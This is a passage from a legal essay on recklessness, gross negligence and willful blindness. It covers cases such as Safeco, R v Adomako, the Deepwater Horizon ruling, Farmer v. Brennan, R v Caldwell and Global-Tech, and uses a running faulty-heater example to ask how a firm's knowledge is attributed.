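The second part uses Learned Hand's comparison of burdens with risks, but the risk must far outweigh the burden. Leaving out the heater's $5 cut-off switch, when the expected harm is $300, looks like indifference. Suppose instead that the only remedy were a new casing at $250. An owner who read the engineer's report and sold the old model would still be negligent, because the casing would cost $50 less per heater than the expected harm. But it would be hard to call him reckless, even though he knew of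 the danger, because the saving was nearly as large as the harm. Under this test, a plaintiff who proves that a firm knew of a danger must also show what the firm could cheaply have done about it.

The U.S. Supreme Court has also treated recklessness as broader in civil law than in criminal law. *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007) concerned insurers that had used credit reports to set prices for new customers without sending the notices that customers may be owed under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act lets consumers recover punitive damages for "willful" violations, and the Court held that these include reckless ones. It also held that civil recklessness includes running a high, unjustified risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known". The Court noted that criminal recklessness also requires actual knowledge of the risk.

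Safeco still won. It had read the notice requirement as not applying to a customer's first policy, and the Court held that this reading was wrong but not unreasonable, because the text was unclear and neither appeals courts nor regulators had given guidance. Since the reading was reasonable, the Court thought it irrelevant whether Safeco had adopted it in good faith. Under this objective test, a firm facing new rules that nobody has interpreted may avoid this kind of recklessness without showing that it sincerely believed it was complying.

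### The English alternative

English criminal law goes further than the Code in punishing people who never noticed a danger. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed for several minutes to notice that a tube carrying oxygen to his patient had come loose during an eye operation. The patient's heart stopped and he died. The House of Lords upheld the anaesthetist's conviction for manslaughter, which did not require proof that he knew anything was wrong. The prosecution had to prove that he owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the death, and that his conduct was bad enough, given the risk of death, for the jury to consider it criminal.

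Under the Code the same man would face a charge of negligent homicide. In England the offense is manslaughter, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The obvious objection to the English test is that jurors must decide whether conduct is a crime by asking whether it was bad enough to be a crime. Lord Mackay, who gave the leading judgment, admitted some circularity but did not think it fatal. The Code's Reporter had made much the same admission about "gross deviation". The English test depends more on the jurors' own judgment, however, because they have no separate finding about awareness to rely on.

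### The Deepwater Horizon ruling

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded off Louisiana while working on the Macondo oil well. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP had leased the site and made the main decisions about the well, Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton provided the cement and helped to monitor the well. Judge Carl Barbier, sitting without a jury, had to decide how blameworthy each firm had been.

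BP had finished drilling and was preparing to seal the well and leave it. Until then, heavy drilling mud had held back the oil and gas. Before removing the mud, the crew had to run a negative pressure test to check whether the cement and steel casing would hold without it. They replaced some of the mud with lighter seawater, released the pressure at the top, and waited. The well passed only if the pressure stayed at zero, because a rise meant something was leaking in. The experts at trial agreed that this is a pass-or-fail test and that an inconclusive result is a fail.

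Pressure on the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch and stayed there. By then, BP's supervisors had moved the test to a second pipe, the kill line. It had no pressure, and nothing flowed from it for thirty minutes. The judge found that a thick fluid had probably blocked the kill line. BP had put the fluid in the well to avoid paying to dispose of it. At about 7:55 p.m. the supervisors declared the test a success, and Transocean's crew agreed. They attributed the 1,400 pounds to a "bladder effect", which no witness at trial had ever heard used to justify passing such a test.

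At 8:52 p.m. Don Vidrine, the BP supervisor on duty, called Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston. Hafle told him that a properly set-up test could not produce pressure on the drill pipe but none on the kill line. Vidrine replied that he was fully satisfied with the test, and Hafle did not pursue the matter, although he could have checked the well's data on his own computer. When the call ended at 9:02, there was still time to shut the well, because gas would not pass the blowout preventer, the valve assembly on the seabed, for another 36 minutes. The pumps stopped at 9:08 for an unrelated check. Vidrine ordered them restarted at 9:14, and the rig exploded at 9:49.

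Neither man testified. The judge knew about the call from notes BP's own investigators took when they interviewed Hafle. BP had stated in its published accident report that there was no evidence that anyone on the rig had consulted outsiders about the pressure. The judge called this "patently false" and inferred that the investigators had left out the call to spare BP further blame.

#### Two definitions and one finding

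The federal government was seeking civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, which sets a much higher maximum if a spill results from "gross negligence or willful misconduct". The Act defines neither term. The government argued for something like California's rule, under which gross negligence is an extreme departure from the care the circumstances require. BP argued for something like Texas's rule, which also requires actual awareness of the risk.

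Judge Barbier sided with the government, mainly because Congress had treated gross negligence as separate from willful misconduct and less serious. Both parties accepted that willful misconduct includes recklessness, so he reasoned that gross negligence could not also mean recklessness. He added that most courts and treatises regard gross negligence as a worse degree of ordinary negligence, and recklessness as a different kind of fault. The first argument depends on a concession by BP. The second relies on how many authorities take that view, and he acknowledged that each side could find cases in its favor. An appeals court had also recently left the point unclear. He therefore decided the case under both definitions and ruled against BP under each.

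Applying the government's definition, he reasoned that the care a person owes increases with the danger. He cited an 1822 opinion by Justice Joseph Story, who thought that leaving a bag of apples briefly in the street was ordinary neglect, but doing the same with a bag of jewels was gross negligence. A blowout in deep water could kill everyone on the rig. The well had been troublesome throughout, and BP's people knew the cement might have failed. Hafle had expected a bad cement job. The test was easy to interpret, which made an honest mistake less likely, and repeating it would have cost very little. He concluded that carrying on was an extreme departure from the care required.

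The judge relied on section 500 for recklessness. He found that after the phone call Vidrine "absolutely knew of facts" that would have led a reasonable supervisor to realize that continuing would probably kill people. He did not find that Vidrine himself had realized this, and section 500 made it unnecessary to decide. There was some evidence that he had, since Vidrine later told investigators that the results had looked "squirrely" and that he had been concerned. Hafle was less certain of the context, but he understood that such readings meant failure and how dangerous it was to misread the test. The judge held that his failure to look further was also reckless.

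The choice of definition would have mattered most here. A defense lawyer under the Model Penal Code would have argued that Vidrine foolishly but sincerely believed in the bladder effect, and so was not conscious of any substantial risk. That might well have created a reasonable doubt. When BP pleaded guilty in 2012 to crimes arising from the disaster, it admitted only that its supervisors had "negligently supervised" the test, which was less than the civil court later found.

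The judge also held, as a second and independent ground, that a series of mistakes could add up to gross negligence or willful misconduct even if each was merely negligent. BP had drilled the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin, skipped a survey of the finished cement, and used the fluid that clogged the kill line. He found that profit drove all three decisions and that, together with several other lapses, they amounted to a "conscious disregard of known risks".

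#### Why the other firms were only negligent

Transocean's crew had seen the same pressure reading of 1,400 pounds per square inch and accepted the same bad explanation, though they had the authority to stop work. They were later slow to shut the well, and the firm had not properly maintained the blowout preventer. The judge still found Transocean negligent, but not grossly negligent or reckless.

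His reasons mostly concern what each side knew and how long it had to think. BP had the final say on the test and could consult engineers ashore, while the drill crew were not trained engineers and did not have all the facts. Most importantly, in his view, nobody had told the crew what Hafle said to Vidrine. Once the well began to flow, the crew had minutes to react, whereas BP had made its choices over a much longer period. The crew had also taken the test seriously and tried to explain the odd readings, and they responded when they saw trouble, although they did so wrongly.

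The distinction is persuasive after the call but weaker before it. The judge thought Vidrine "likely knew" enough by 7:55 p.m., when the crew had the same readings. Since section 500 covers people who fail to appreciate obvious dangers, one could argue that the crew were reckless too. The best answer is that the danger was obvious to a reasonable supervisor with an engineer's resources, but less so to a driller who had just heard the client approve the result. The specialist's objection removes most of the doubt from 9:02 onward, because by then one of BP's own senior engineers had told BP, but not Transocean, that the readings made no sense.

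Halliburton avoided a finding of gross negligence for another reason. Its cement was unstable, it had been slow to test the mixture and had not disclosed all the results, and after the accident it destroyed computer simulations. The judge called its conduct "egregious". But he found that the cement had failed because it was in the wrong place, not because it was unstable, so he assigned no fault for the instability. Halliburton's only remaining fault was a small lapse in monitoring the well. The judge was less strict about causation when assessing BP's state of mind. BP had pumped the same cement without a successful stability test, and he treated this as further evidence that BP was willing to proceed in the face of a known risk, even though it had not caused the blowout. A warning about one defect can therefore help to prove recklessness about another, even if the first defect caused no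 harm.

#### What the finding cost

Judge Barbier divided the fault for the accident 67 percent to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. He thought BP's conduct bad enough for punitive damages but could not award them, because of a rule in his circuit about whose recklessness counts as a company's.

The Clean Water Act penalty had no such obstacle. For a spill without gross negligence or willful misconduct, the maximum was $1,100 a barrel. With it, the judge later settled on $4,300, rejecting BP's argument for $3,000, as Marine Link's *BP Bid to Cut Gulf Spill fine Denied* (2015) reported. By then he had also determined the size of the spill, which Oil & Gas Journal's *BP could be fined up to $13.7 billion for Macondo spill* (2015) gives as 3.19 million barrels. The maximum penalties were therefore:

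3.19 million × $1,100 ≈ $3.5 billion (ordinary negligence or no negligence)

3.19 million × $4,300 ≈ $13.7 billion (gross negligence or willful misconduct)

BP settled before the judge set the penalty. According to EPA's *Deepwater Horizon*, the company agreed in October 2015 to pay a Clean Water Act penalty of $5.5 billion, roughly $2 billion more than the maximum it would have faced if the judge had found only ordinary negligence.

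## Must the firm have noticed the risk, or is it enough that it avoided finding out?

Judge Barbier could call Don Vidrine reckless without deciding whether Vidrine had realized how dangerous it was to continue. A prosecutor working under the Model Penal Code would have had to prove that he realized it. People rarely admit that they recognized a danger, so jurors usually have to infer it from other evidence. If someone deliberately avoided finding out, jurors may be able to infer only that he suspected the danger.

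### Proving awareness without a confession

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994) explains how to prove awareness in a suit over prison violence. In 1989 federal officials moved Dee Farmer, a transgender woman, to a men's penitentiary, where she joined the general population. She alleged that another inmate beat and raped her within two weeks, and she sued under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. Prisoners who bring such claims must show that officials were "deliberately indifferent" to their safety, a phrase the Court had never defined. Farmer argued that it covered dangers the officials should have known about. The Court instead adopted the criminal law's version of recklessness, under which an official must know facts that point to a substantial risk of serious harm, "and he must also draw the inference".

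The Court made this choice because the Eighth Amendment forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and an official who is unaware of a danger has not inflicted a punishment. That reason doesn't apply to manufacturers, but the Court's account of how to prove knowledge is more general. Jurors may rely on circumstantial evidence, and they may infer that an official knew of a risk from the fact that it was obvious. For example, it could be enough to show that attacks in a prison were long-standing and well documented, and that the official had probably seen the records. But jurors don't have to draw this inference, because people sometimes fail to notice obvious risks.

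Under *Farmer*, the obviousness of a danger is only evidence that the defendant saw it, whereas under the Restatement or *Safeco*, failing to see an obvious danger can itself be reckless. If jurors find the danger obvious but believe a defendant who says he missed it, he is not reckless under *Farmer* but can be under the other two.

The opinion also says that officials can reply that they did not know the underlying facts, or that they knew them but believed, "albeit unsoundly", that there was little or no risk. They can also reply that they knew of the risk and responded reasonably, even if the harm happened anyway. The heater company's owner could say that he never learned of the scorched returns, or that he thought customers had caused the damage by draping towels over their heaters. Or he could show that he recalled the whole batch at once but failed to reach one buyer in time. He would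 not be excused because he couldn't have known which customer would be hurt. The Court cited the manslaughter conviction of a Massachusetts nightclub owner who was not excused even though he could not have known who would die in a fire.

Farmer had not told the officials that she was afraid, and the trial court ruled against her for that reason. The Supreme Court sent the case back, partly because the trial court may have given her silence too much weight, since officials can learn of a danger in other ways. By the same reasoning, a firm whose engineers never warned it may still have known of a defect from its own records.

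The full Eleventh Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, read *Farmer* to require that the defendant knew his own acts or omissions put the plaintiff at substantial risk. That could matter in a large firm, where a manager may know that the heaters overheat but wrongly believe that a colleague has stopped the shipments. He would know about the hazard but arguably not that his own inaction was putting anyone in danger.

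### What the defendant believed at the time

After an accident, a firm's lawyers can often find a respectable reason for what the firm did. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023) limits how much such a reason helps. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, often cap what they pay a pharmacy for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The plaintiffs alleged that for years SuperValu and Safeway offered customers discounts but reported their higher retail prices to the government. They sued under the False Claims Act, which imposes liability on anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim. They presented evidence that the companies thought their discounted prices were the usual ones and had tried to keep regulators from finding out about those prices.

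The appeals court ruled for the companies without deciding what they had believed. Relying on *Safeco*, it held that they could not have acted knowingly if their conduct fitted a reasonable reading of an unclear phrase. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the test under the Act is what the defendant thought when it submitted the claim, so a company that understood the phrase is not excused because other people might honestly have misread it. The Court left open whether these companies had known that their claims were false.

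The Court also said that *Safeco* had interpreted a different statute and had not created a purely objective safe harbor. A firm facing unclear rules therefore has less protection than *Safeco* alone would suggest, especially if its emails show that it never believed the interpretation its lawyers now defend.

Timing matters for recklessness under the Code as it did for fraud in *SuperValu*, because a person must disregard the risk when he acts. The heater's owner doesn't make his January shipments reckless by first hearing of fires in March. A safety analysis that persuaded him in January is good evidence for the defense. One he commissions in April may show that the heater was safer than the prosecution claims, but it can't show what he was thinking in January.

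### Caldwell and its reversal

For about two decades, English courts could convict some defendants of recklessness without proof that they had noticed the risk. The rule came from *R v Caldwell*, which the House of Lords decided in March 1981. The defendant had got drunk and set fire to the hotel where he worked, with guests inside. He pleaded guilty to arson, according to a case summary published with *Regina v Lawrence (Stephen)*, a related appeal. He denied the more serious charge of being reckless about endangering life, saying that he had been too drunk to think of the guests.

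Lord Diplock, writing for the majority, thought that a person who doesn't bother to consider an obvious risk may be just as blameworthy as one who sees it and goes ahead. *Carry on Caldwell*, Seneviratne's case note on a later appeal, sets out the test that followed. The defendant's act had to create an obvious and serious risk of damage, and the defendant had to have either given no thought to the possibility of such a risk or recognized some risk and gone ahead anyway.

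The Lords could have decided Caldwell's own case on narrower grounds, because English courts had already held that getting drunk voluntarily is no defense to a crime of recklessness. Similarly, under section 2.08(2) of the Model Penal Code, someone who misses a risk because he chose to get drunk counts as reckless if he would have noticed it sober. Yaffe's *Intoxication, Recklessness, and Negligence* (2012) defends this rule with qualifications. But Lord Diplock's test also covered sober people, including some who could not have seen the risk however hard they thought. One English court dismissed a case against a 14-year-old girl of below-average intelligence after finding that the risk would not have been obvious to her even if she had considered it. In 1983 a higher court reluctantly allowed the prosecutor's appeal because it considered itself bound by *Caldwell*.

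The test also left a gap. Someone who considered whether there was a risk and wrongly decided there was none had neither failed to think nor recognized a risk, so he was apparently not reckless. A defendant made this argument in 1987 but lost on the facts. The distinction is defensible, since a person who stops to think has at least taken some trouble. But it means that a firm could be in a stronger legal position if it held a hasty and foolish safety meeting than if it held none.

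*R v G* (2003) ended the rule. Two boys, aged 11 and 12, went into the yard behind a shop, lit newspapers and threw them under a plastic bin. They left, expecting the paper to burn itself out on the concrete. The bin caught fire and the flames spread to the shop and nearby buildings, causing about £1 million of damage. The trial judge told the jury to make no allowance for the boys' age, and the jury convicted them of arson.

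The House of Lords quashed the convictions and overruled *Caldwell* (1981). Lord Bingham reasoned that a conviction for a serious crime should require a culpable state of mind, and that a person who genuinely doesn't see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative but not deserve such a conviction. He also thought the *Caldwell* majority had misread what Parliament meant by "reckless", and that the rule could plainly produce unfair results. Under the test that replaced it, which Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases* sets out in part, a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that risk. Unlike the Code, the test does not require the risk to be substantial.

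The boys' case was a sympathetic one in which to abandon the old rule. Some academics had proposed a narrower reform that would have let defendants show that they lacked the capacity to foresee the risk. It would have protected the boys and the 14-year-old girl, but not a competent manufacturer that never thought about fire. The Lords chose to protect the manufacturer as well, at least from this charge. If the fire killed someone, the owner could still be tried for gross negligence manslaughter under *Adomako*, which doesn't require proof that he noticed the danger.

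### Willful blindness

A person who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it is in a different position from the boys. In Yaffe's example, a driver about to cross a border sees someone loading the secret compartment of his car and says, "Don't tell me what you just put in there!" He does not know that he is carrying drugs, but American courts allow a jury to convict him of knowingly importing them.

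Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code covers crimes that require knowledge that a particular fact exists. A person meets that requirement if he is "aware of a high probability" of the fact, unless he actually believes that it does not exist. The Code gives no figure for "high", and its definition does not require that the person took steps to stay ignorant.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether avoiding knowledge can count as having it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. The French company SEB had patented a home fryer with an outer surface that stayed cool. In 1997 an American competitor, Sunbeam, asked a Hong Kong manufacturer, Pentalpha, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but did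 not tell him it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a favorable opinion.

SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The Supreme Court held that this claim requires knowledge of the infringement, but that willful blindness can take the place of knowledge. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The Court reasoned that such a defendant can "almost be said to have actually known" the fact. The lower court had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk, but the Supreme Court thought that standard too easy to meet because it would cover people who were merely reckless.

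The Court still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha. The firm had researched the market and knew that SEB's fryer was valuable. Its president, John Sham, held American patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no American patent markings. The Court found the silence toward the lawyer even more revealing. It could think of no reason for it except to create "plausible deniability". When Sham had the chance to explain at trial, he said only that patent searches were difficult.

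Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented because he thought willful blindness is not knowledge. A person can think something is probably true and still conclude, on balance, that it isn't. The Code protects such a person through its exception for actual belief, but the Court's two requirements do not mention that exception. Kennedy also thought the doctrine unnecessary, since evidence that a person avoided the truth often shows that he already knew it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the ruling was the first in which the Court held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and that it might apply to every federal crime with a knowledge requirement.

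Other rules are easier to satisfy. In *SuperValu*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that "deliberate ignorance" under the False Claims Act requires only that a defendant be aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoid checking it. In a footnote in *Farmer*, the Court said that a prison official could not escape liability if he knew that staff were giving flu shots with a single needle and refused to listen to a subordinate who he strongly suspected would explain the risk of infection. Under *Global-Tech*, lawyers might argue about whether merely refusing to listen counts as a deliberate action.

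### Three owners without a test result

Suppose a standard overheating test costs $20,000, and three owners each ship 10,000 heaters without running it. Every batch has the same wiring fault, and one heater in 2,000 will start a fire.

The first owner has never thought of running such a test. If jurors believe the danger never crossed his mind, he is at most negligent.

The second owner knows about the test and skips it to save money. Whether he is reckless depends on why he thought he could do without it. If he believed that heaters like his always pass, he is only negligent. If he suspected a fault but decided that $20,000 was too much to pay to find out, he was aware of a risk, and he is reckless if he understood it to be large enough. Even then, he is probably not willfully blind, because he was avoiding the bill and would have welcomed the result if the test had been free.

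The third owner would have turned down the free test too. He had booked the laboratory and canceled because he feared the result. This fear makes him easier to convict than the others, since he could not have been afraid of the result without some awareness of the danger. Suppose he thought there was a 30 percent chance that his batch had the fault, and knew how often faulty heaters catch fire. By his own estimate, the expected number of fires was:

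0.3 × 10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5

At $600,000 per fire, the expected harm is $900,000. The test and a $5 cut-off switch for every heater would have cost $70,000 in total. A jury could easily find him reckless, although a 30 percent chance is probably too low to count as the "high probability" that willful blindness requires.

If an engineer had told the owner that the batch would almost certainly fail, and he had believed it, he would also be willfully blind to the fault. This adds little to a manslaughter charge, which requires only recklessness. It matters much more when a crime requires knowledge, for example if he certifies to a regulator that he knows of no wiring fault. Willful blindness also doesn't automatically turn manslaughter into murder, because Section 2.02(7) concerns the existence of a fact, such as the faulty wiring, while a knowing killing requires the owner to be practically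 certain that a death will follow.

| Owner | Model Penal Code | *Caldwell*, where it applied | *Global-Tech* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never thought of the test | Negligent | Reckless if the risk was obvious and serious | Not willfully blind |
| Skipped it to save money, sure that the heaters were safe | Negligent | Probably not reckless, because of the gap | Not willfully blind |
| Skipped it to save money, suspecting a fault | Reckless if he saw the risk as substantial | Reckless | Probably not willfully blind |
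| Canceled it because he feared the result | Reckless if he saw the risk as substantial | Reckless | Willfully blind if he thought the fault highly probable |

In practice, it is hard to tell which owners canceled a test because they feared the result. The cancellation alone does not prove fear, since the owner may have changed the design or found a better laboratory. The evidence is stronger if he canceled the day after a prototype smoked, gave no reason, and never booked another test. An email saying that a failed result would have to go in the file would be even stronger evidence.

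### Is it fair to blame someone who did not notice?

The Code allows punishment for criminal negligence, though sparingly. Alexander and Ferzan would abolish it. Elsewhere in the book that contains *The Essence of Culpability*, they argue that people are not to blame for risks they don't notice. In one of their examples, Sam and Ruth are bathing their small child when guests arrive for a dinner party. They leave the water running, intending to come back in plenty of time, but the guests distract them, they forget, and the child drowns. Alexander and Ferzan argue that once Sam and Ruth had forgotten the child, they had no power to bring the thought back. They also argue that the criminal law should not punish Sam and Ruth, because they never chose to put the child in danger.

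This describes well how forgetting feels, but it excuses too much. David Dolinko, reviewing the book, imagined telling his wife that he had missed their lunch because he had no power to retrieve the memory of it. She would think he was joking. The example is also unclear, because leaving the child at all may have been a conscious risk when one parent could have stayed in the bathroom while the other opened the door.

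H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, gave the classic defense of blaming people for negligence. He argued that inadvertence does not in itself rule out blame, because we expect people to use the capacities they have, including the capacity to stop and think before they act. He thought people should be punished for negligence only if they failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and could have taken those precautions given their own capacities. The boys in *R v G* may well have failed to take such precautions, but they had a strong argument that they could not have taken them.

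Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore reached a more limited conclusion in 2011, after examining five explanations of why a negligent person might be culpable. They found that each works for only some cases. One is Hart's idea of an unused capacity. Others rely on a defect of character, or on an earlier failure to correct such a defect. They also considered people who knowingly break a fixed rule of precaution, such as a rule to check the mirror before changing lanes, without thinking about the accident it is meant to prevent. Hurd and Moore accept that people can be blamed in cases like these, but don't think that inadvertently creating an unreasonable risk is blameworthy by itself.

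Deliberate ignorance is easier to condemn, but it is not obviously as bad as knowledge. Kennedy compared a lawyer who knowingly presents false testimony with one who avoids learning that his client, who denies being the shooter, is lying. He thought it unclear whether the second lawyer is equally culpable, and suggested that this might depend on why the lawyer stayed ignorant. Yaffe argues that if ignorance can be as bad as knowledge because of what it shows about someone's attitude to other people, it should be as bad however the person came to be ignorant. Yet courts treat ignorance as knowledge only when the person is to blame for being ignorant.

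Alexander Sarch argues in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that the willfully ignorant person typically does two things wrong. He acts despite a risk he knows about, which is already reckless, and he breaches a duty to inform himself before acting. Together these can be as bad as acting with knowledge, but only if the breach is serious enough. The origin of the ignorance therefore matters, because avoiding the knowledge is itself a wrong. It also follows that courts go too far if they treat every case of willful blindness as equal to knowledge. On this view, the third owner is seriously at fault. His duty to find out was strong because the danger was fatal, the test was cheap, and his customers could not run it themselves.

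### From people to firms

Alexander and Ferzan's argument is much weaker when the defendant is a firm. Sam and Ruth had only their own memories to rely on, but a company can require a signature before anything ships, so that someone has to think about fire even if everyone would otherwise have forgotten it. When a company has no such procedure, it is often because somebody decided what to spend on safety. Even if that decision was conscious, it does not follow that anyone had this particular danger in mind. The manager who cut the testing budget may have felt only a vague unease, which raises the problem of opaque recklessness again.

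Hart's second condition is usually easy to meet, because a firm that can design and sell a heater can nearly always test one. The exception is a new kind of product whose dangers nobody yet knows how to measure. A firm might fairly say that it could not have found out about those dangers, but it would have a harder time explaining why it sold the product before anyone could measure them.

Hurd and Moore's point about fixed rules may be even more useful, because firms write such rules for themselves. If the heater company's manual requires an overheating test and the owner knowingly skips it, he has chosen to break a rule whose purpose he understands. This does not make him reckless under the Code unless he was also aware of a substantial risk, but it answers the complaint that he made no blameworthy choice. Blaming a firm for a defect of character fits less well, because it has a character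 only in a loose sense, although people speak of a careless corporate culture.

Sarch's duty to inform oneself also applies here, though Kennedy's remark about motives suggests an exception for firms with a good reason not to look. An employer that declines to read its workers' medical files may miss signs of a hazard, but it has such a reason. By contrast, a firm that cancels a safety test to keep a bad result out of its records does not. In *Farmer* the Court doubted that a subjective test would encourage prison officials to stay ignorant of obvious dangers. That doubt seems less justified for companies with legal departments. Pentalpha, for example, paid for a legal opinion but withheld the one fact that would have made it useful.

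Lord Bingham's concern about convicting the merely stupid applies fully to an individual manager, who may go to prison. It is weaker for a company, which can only pay money or change its practices, though its shareholders and workers may bear some of the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court has accepted an objective standard for some organizations. Under its 1989 decision in *Canton v. Harris*, a city can be liable for failing to train its employees if the need for training was obvious, whether or not any official noticed. Farmer wanted the same test for prison officials. The Court refused, partly because *Canton* concerned a city's responsibility for its employees, and remarked that identifying a government body's subjective state of mind would involve "considerable conceptual difficulty". A company presents much the same difficulty, and a court that requires actual awareness must first decide whose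 awareness counts as the company's.

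## Whose knowledge counts as the firm's?

When one man owns a company and makes every decision, his state of mind is the company's. Suppose instead that the heater company has grown to four hundred employees. A tester finds that one heater in 2,000 will start a fire and writes a memo objecting to the sale. The memo never reaches the executive who approves the sale, and a customer dies. A reckless person is aware of a risk and disregards it, but neither the tester nor the executive did both. The tester was aware of the risk and objected to it, while the executive went ahead without knowing about it.

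Legal systems have several ways of deciding whether a company that deployed an AI system despite warnings was reckless. These methods differ mainly in how senior a person must be before their state of mind counts as the firm's.

### An employee of any rank

Federal criminal law has the broadest rule, borrowed from the civil doctrine that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. A corporation is guilty if an employee, however junior, commits the offense within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for paying illegal rebates to shippers, rejecting the railroad's argument that convicting it would punish innocent shareholders. Many states follow the same rule.

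If a junior manager reads the tester's memo, understands it and ships the heaters anyway, this rule makes the company reckless. The rule helps a prosecutor less when one employee understood the danger and another took the risk.

The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) went further. Thirty-one times in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount, and willfully failing to do so was a crime. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

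The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that jurors could then convict it merely for negligently running a poor communications network. The First Circuit approved the instruction, which lawyers call the collective knowledge doctrine. It reasoned that large companies divide information among their staff, and that a company should not escape liability because no single employee knew everything.

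To convict the bank, the jurors had to find knowledge and also willfulness, either in a particular employee or in the bank's "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. There was evidence of both kinds of willfulness. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees had speculated that he was a bookie, yet nobody asked whether his withdrawals were reportable. The jury convicted the bank but acquitted Murphy and another head teller of aiding the offense. That may mean that the jurors relied on the bank's indifference rather than on any one person's guilt, though a general verdict doesn't show which ground they used.

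### Can fragments add up to conscious disregard?

Later courts have been reluctant to extend the doctrine from knowledge to intent. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out a verdict against Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor accused of hiding conflicts of interest from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because the jury instruction allowed jurors to find guilty knowledge by combining innocent facts known to employees who might never have spoken to one another. The same court had earlier read *Bank of New England* narrowly, as allowing a jury to add up what employees knew but still requiring it to find that a particular employee had wrongful intent.

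This distinction is sensible. Facts known to different employees can be added together because each fact stays true whatever the other employees know. An intention depends on what one person knows when he chooses, so three employees who each do their jobs innocently do not together have a guilty purpose.

Conscious disregard is harder to classify, because it combines knowledge of a risk with a choice to run it. Suppose the heater company's laboratory knows that the wiring runs hot, customer service has had three scorched heaters returned, and marketing knows that parents leave the heaters on overnight in children's bedrooms. Together these facts point to a serious danger of fatal fires, but no one at the company has combined them and drawn the inference that *Farmer* requires. The company was therefore not reckless under that test or the Model Penal Code's.

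Section 500 of the Restatement leads to a different answer, because it covers people who know facts that should alarm them but fail to recognize the danger. If a court adds up what the three departments knew, the company fits this definition fairly well. Collective knowledge therefore seems most dangerous to firms in civil suits that apply the Restatement's broader definition of recklessness. Even there, a court might hesitate to find recklessness, because the complaint is that the departments were negligent in not talking to each other.

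The tester's memo raises a different problem. The tester understood the whole danger, so the firm's knowledge doesn't have to be pieced together from what several employees knew. But she didn't make the decision to go ahead, and the executive who did was unaware of the danger. Combining her knowledge with the executive's approval would attribute to the firm a disregard for the danger that no person in it had.

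A prosecutor would do better to look for organizational indifference. If managers designed the approval process so that test results didn't reach the person approving the sale, and understood what might result, they consciously took a risk when they designed it. Judge Barbier did hold that a series of lapses at BP together amounted to conscious disregard, but he was applying civil law and had already found two BP employees reckless.

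A firm's later conduct can also be evidence of earlier indifference. In August 1984 the bank learned that investigators were looking at McDonough's withdrawals, but still filed nothing for nine months. The First Circuit let jurors consider this when deciding what the bank's attitude had been before August. By the same reasoning, if the heater company keeps shipping after the first fatal fire, jurors may more readily believe it was indifferent all along.

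### Senior people only

For ordinary crimes such as manslaughter, the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code has a narrower rule. Under section 2.07(1)(c), a corporation is guilty only if its board or a "high managerial agent" has "authorized, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated" the offense. The term covers every officer of the company and any other agent senior enough that one can fairly take what he does as company policy.

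The Code keeps something like the federal rule for minor violations, and for offenses outside the Code that the legislature plainly meant to apply to corporations. In these cases, the company usually has a defense if it proves that the responsible senior manager used due diligence to prevent the offense. A company can also be guilty without senior involvement when the crime is failing to perform a specific duty that the law imposes on corporations. If a statute required the heater company to report fire hazards to a regulator, the company might be guilty of not reporting even though the memo never reached an executive. The employee primarily responsible for reporting would be personally accountable if they recklessly failed to do it.

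The words "recklessly tolerated" matter most when staff have given warnings. Suppose a vice president knows that plant managers sometimes ship batches that have failed a fire test, and she lets the practice continue. If one of them knowingly ships a dangerous batch and a customer dies, she has probably tolerated his crime recklessly, even if she never heard of that batch. But he must have committed a crime for her to tolerate. If he had not seen the test result, he was at most negligent, and a prosecutor would have to show that the vice president herself was reckless about the death to convict the company of reckless manslaughter.

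Other versions of the rule are stricter or looser. The Tennessee Courts' *Corporate Liability* uses the phrase "knowingly tolerated" in a model jury instruction on failures to perform such duties, and a manager who was only reckless would not meet that standard. Australia's federal criminal code lets a prosecutor rely on a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*. The prosecutor then doesn't need to find a guilty individual, but jurors have to decide what the company's culture was, which may be no easier.

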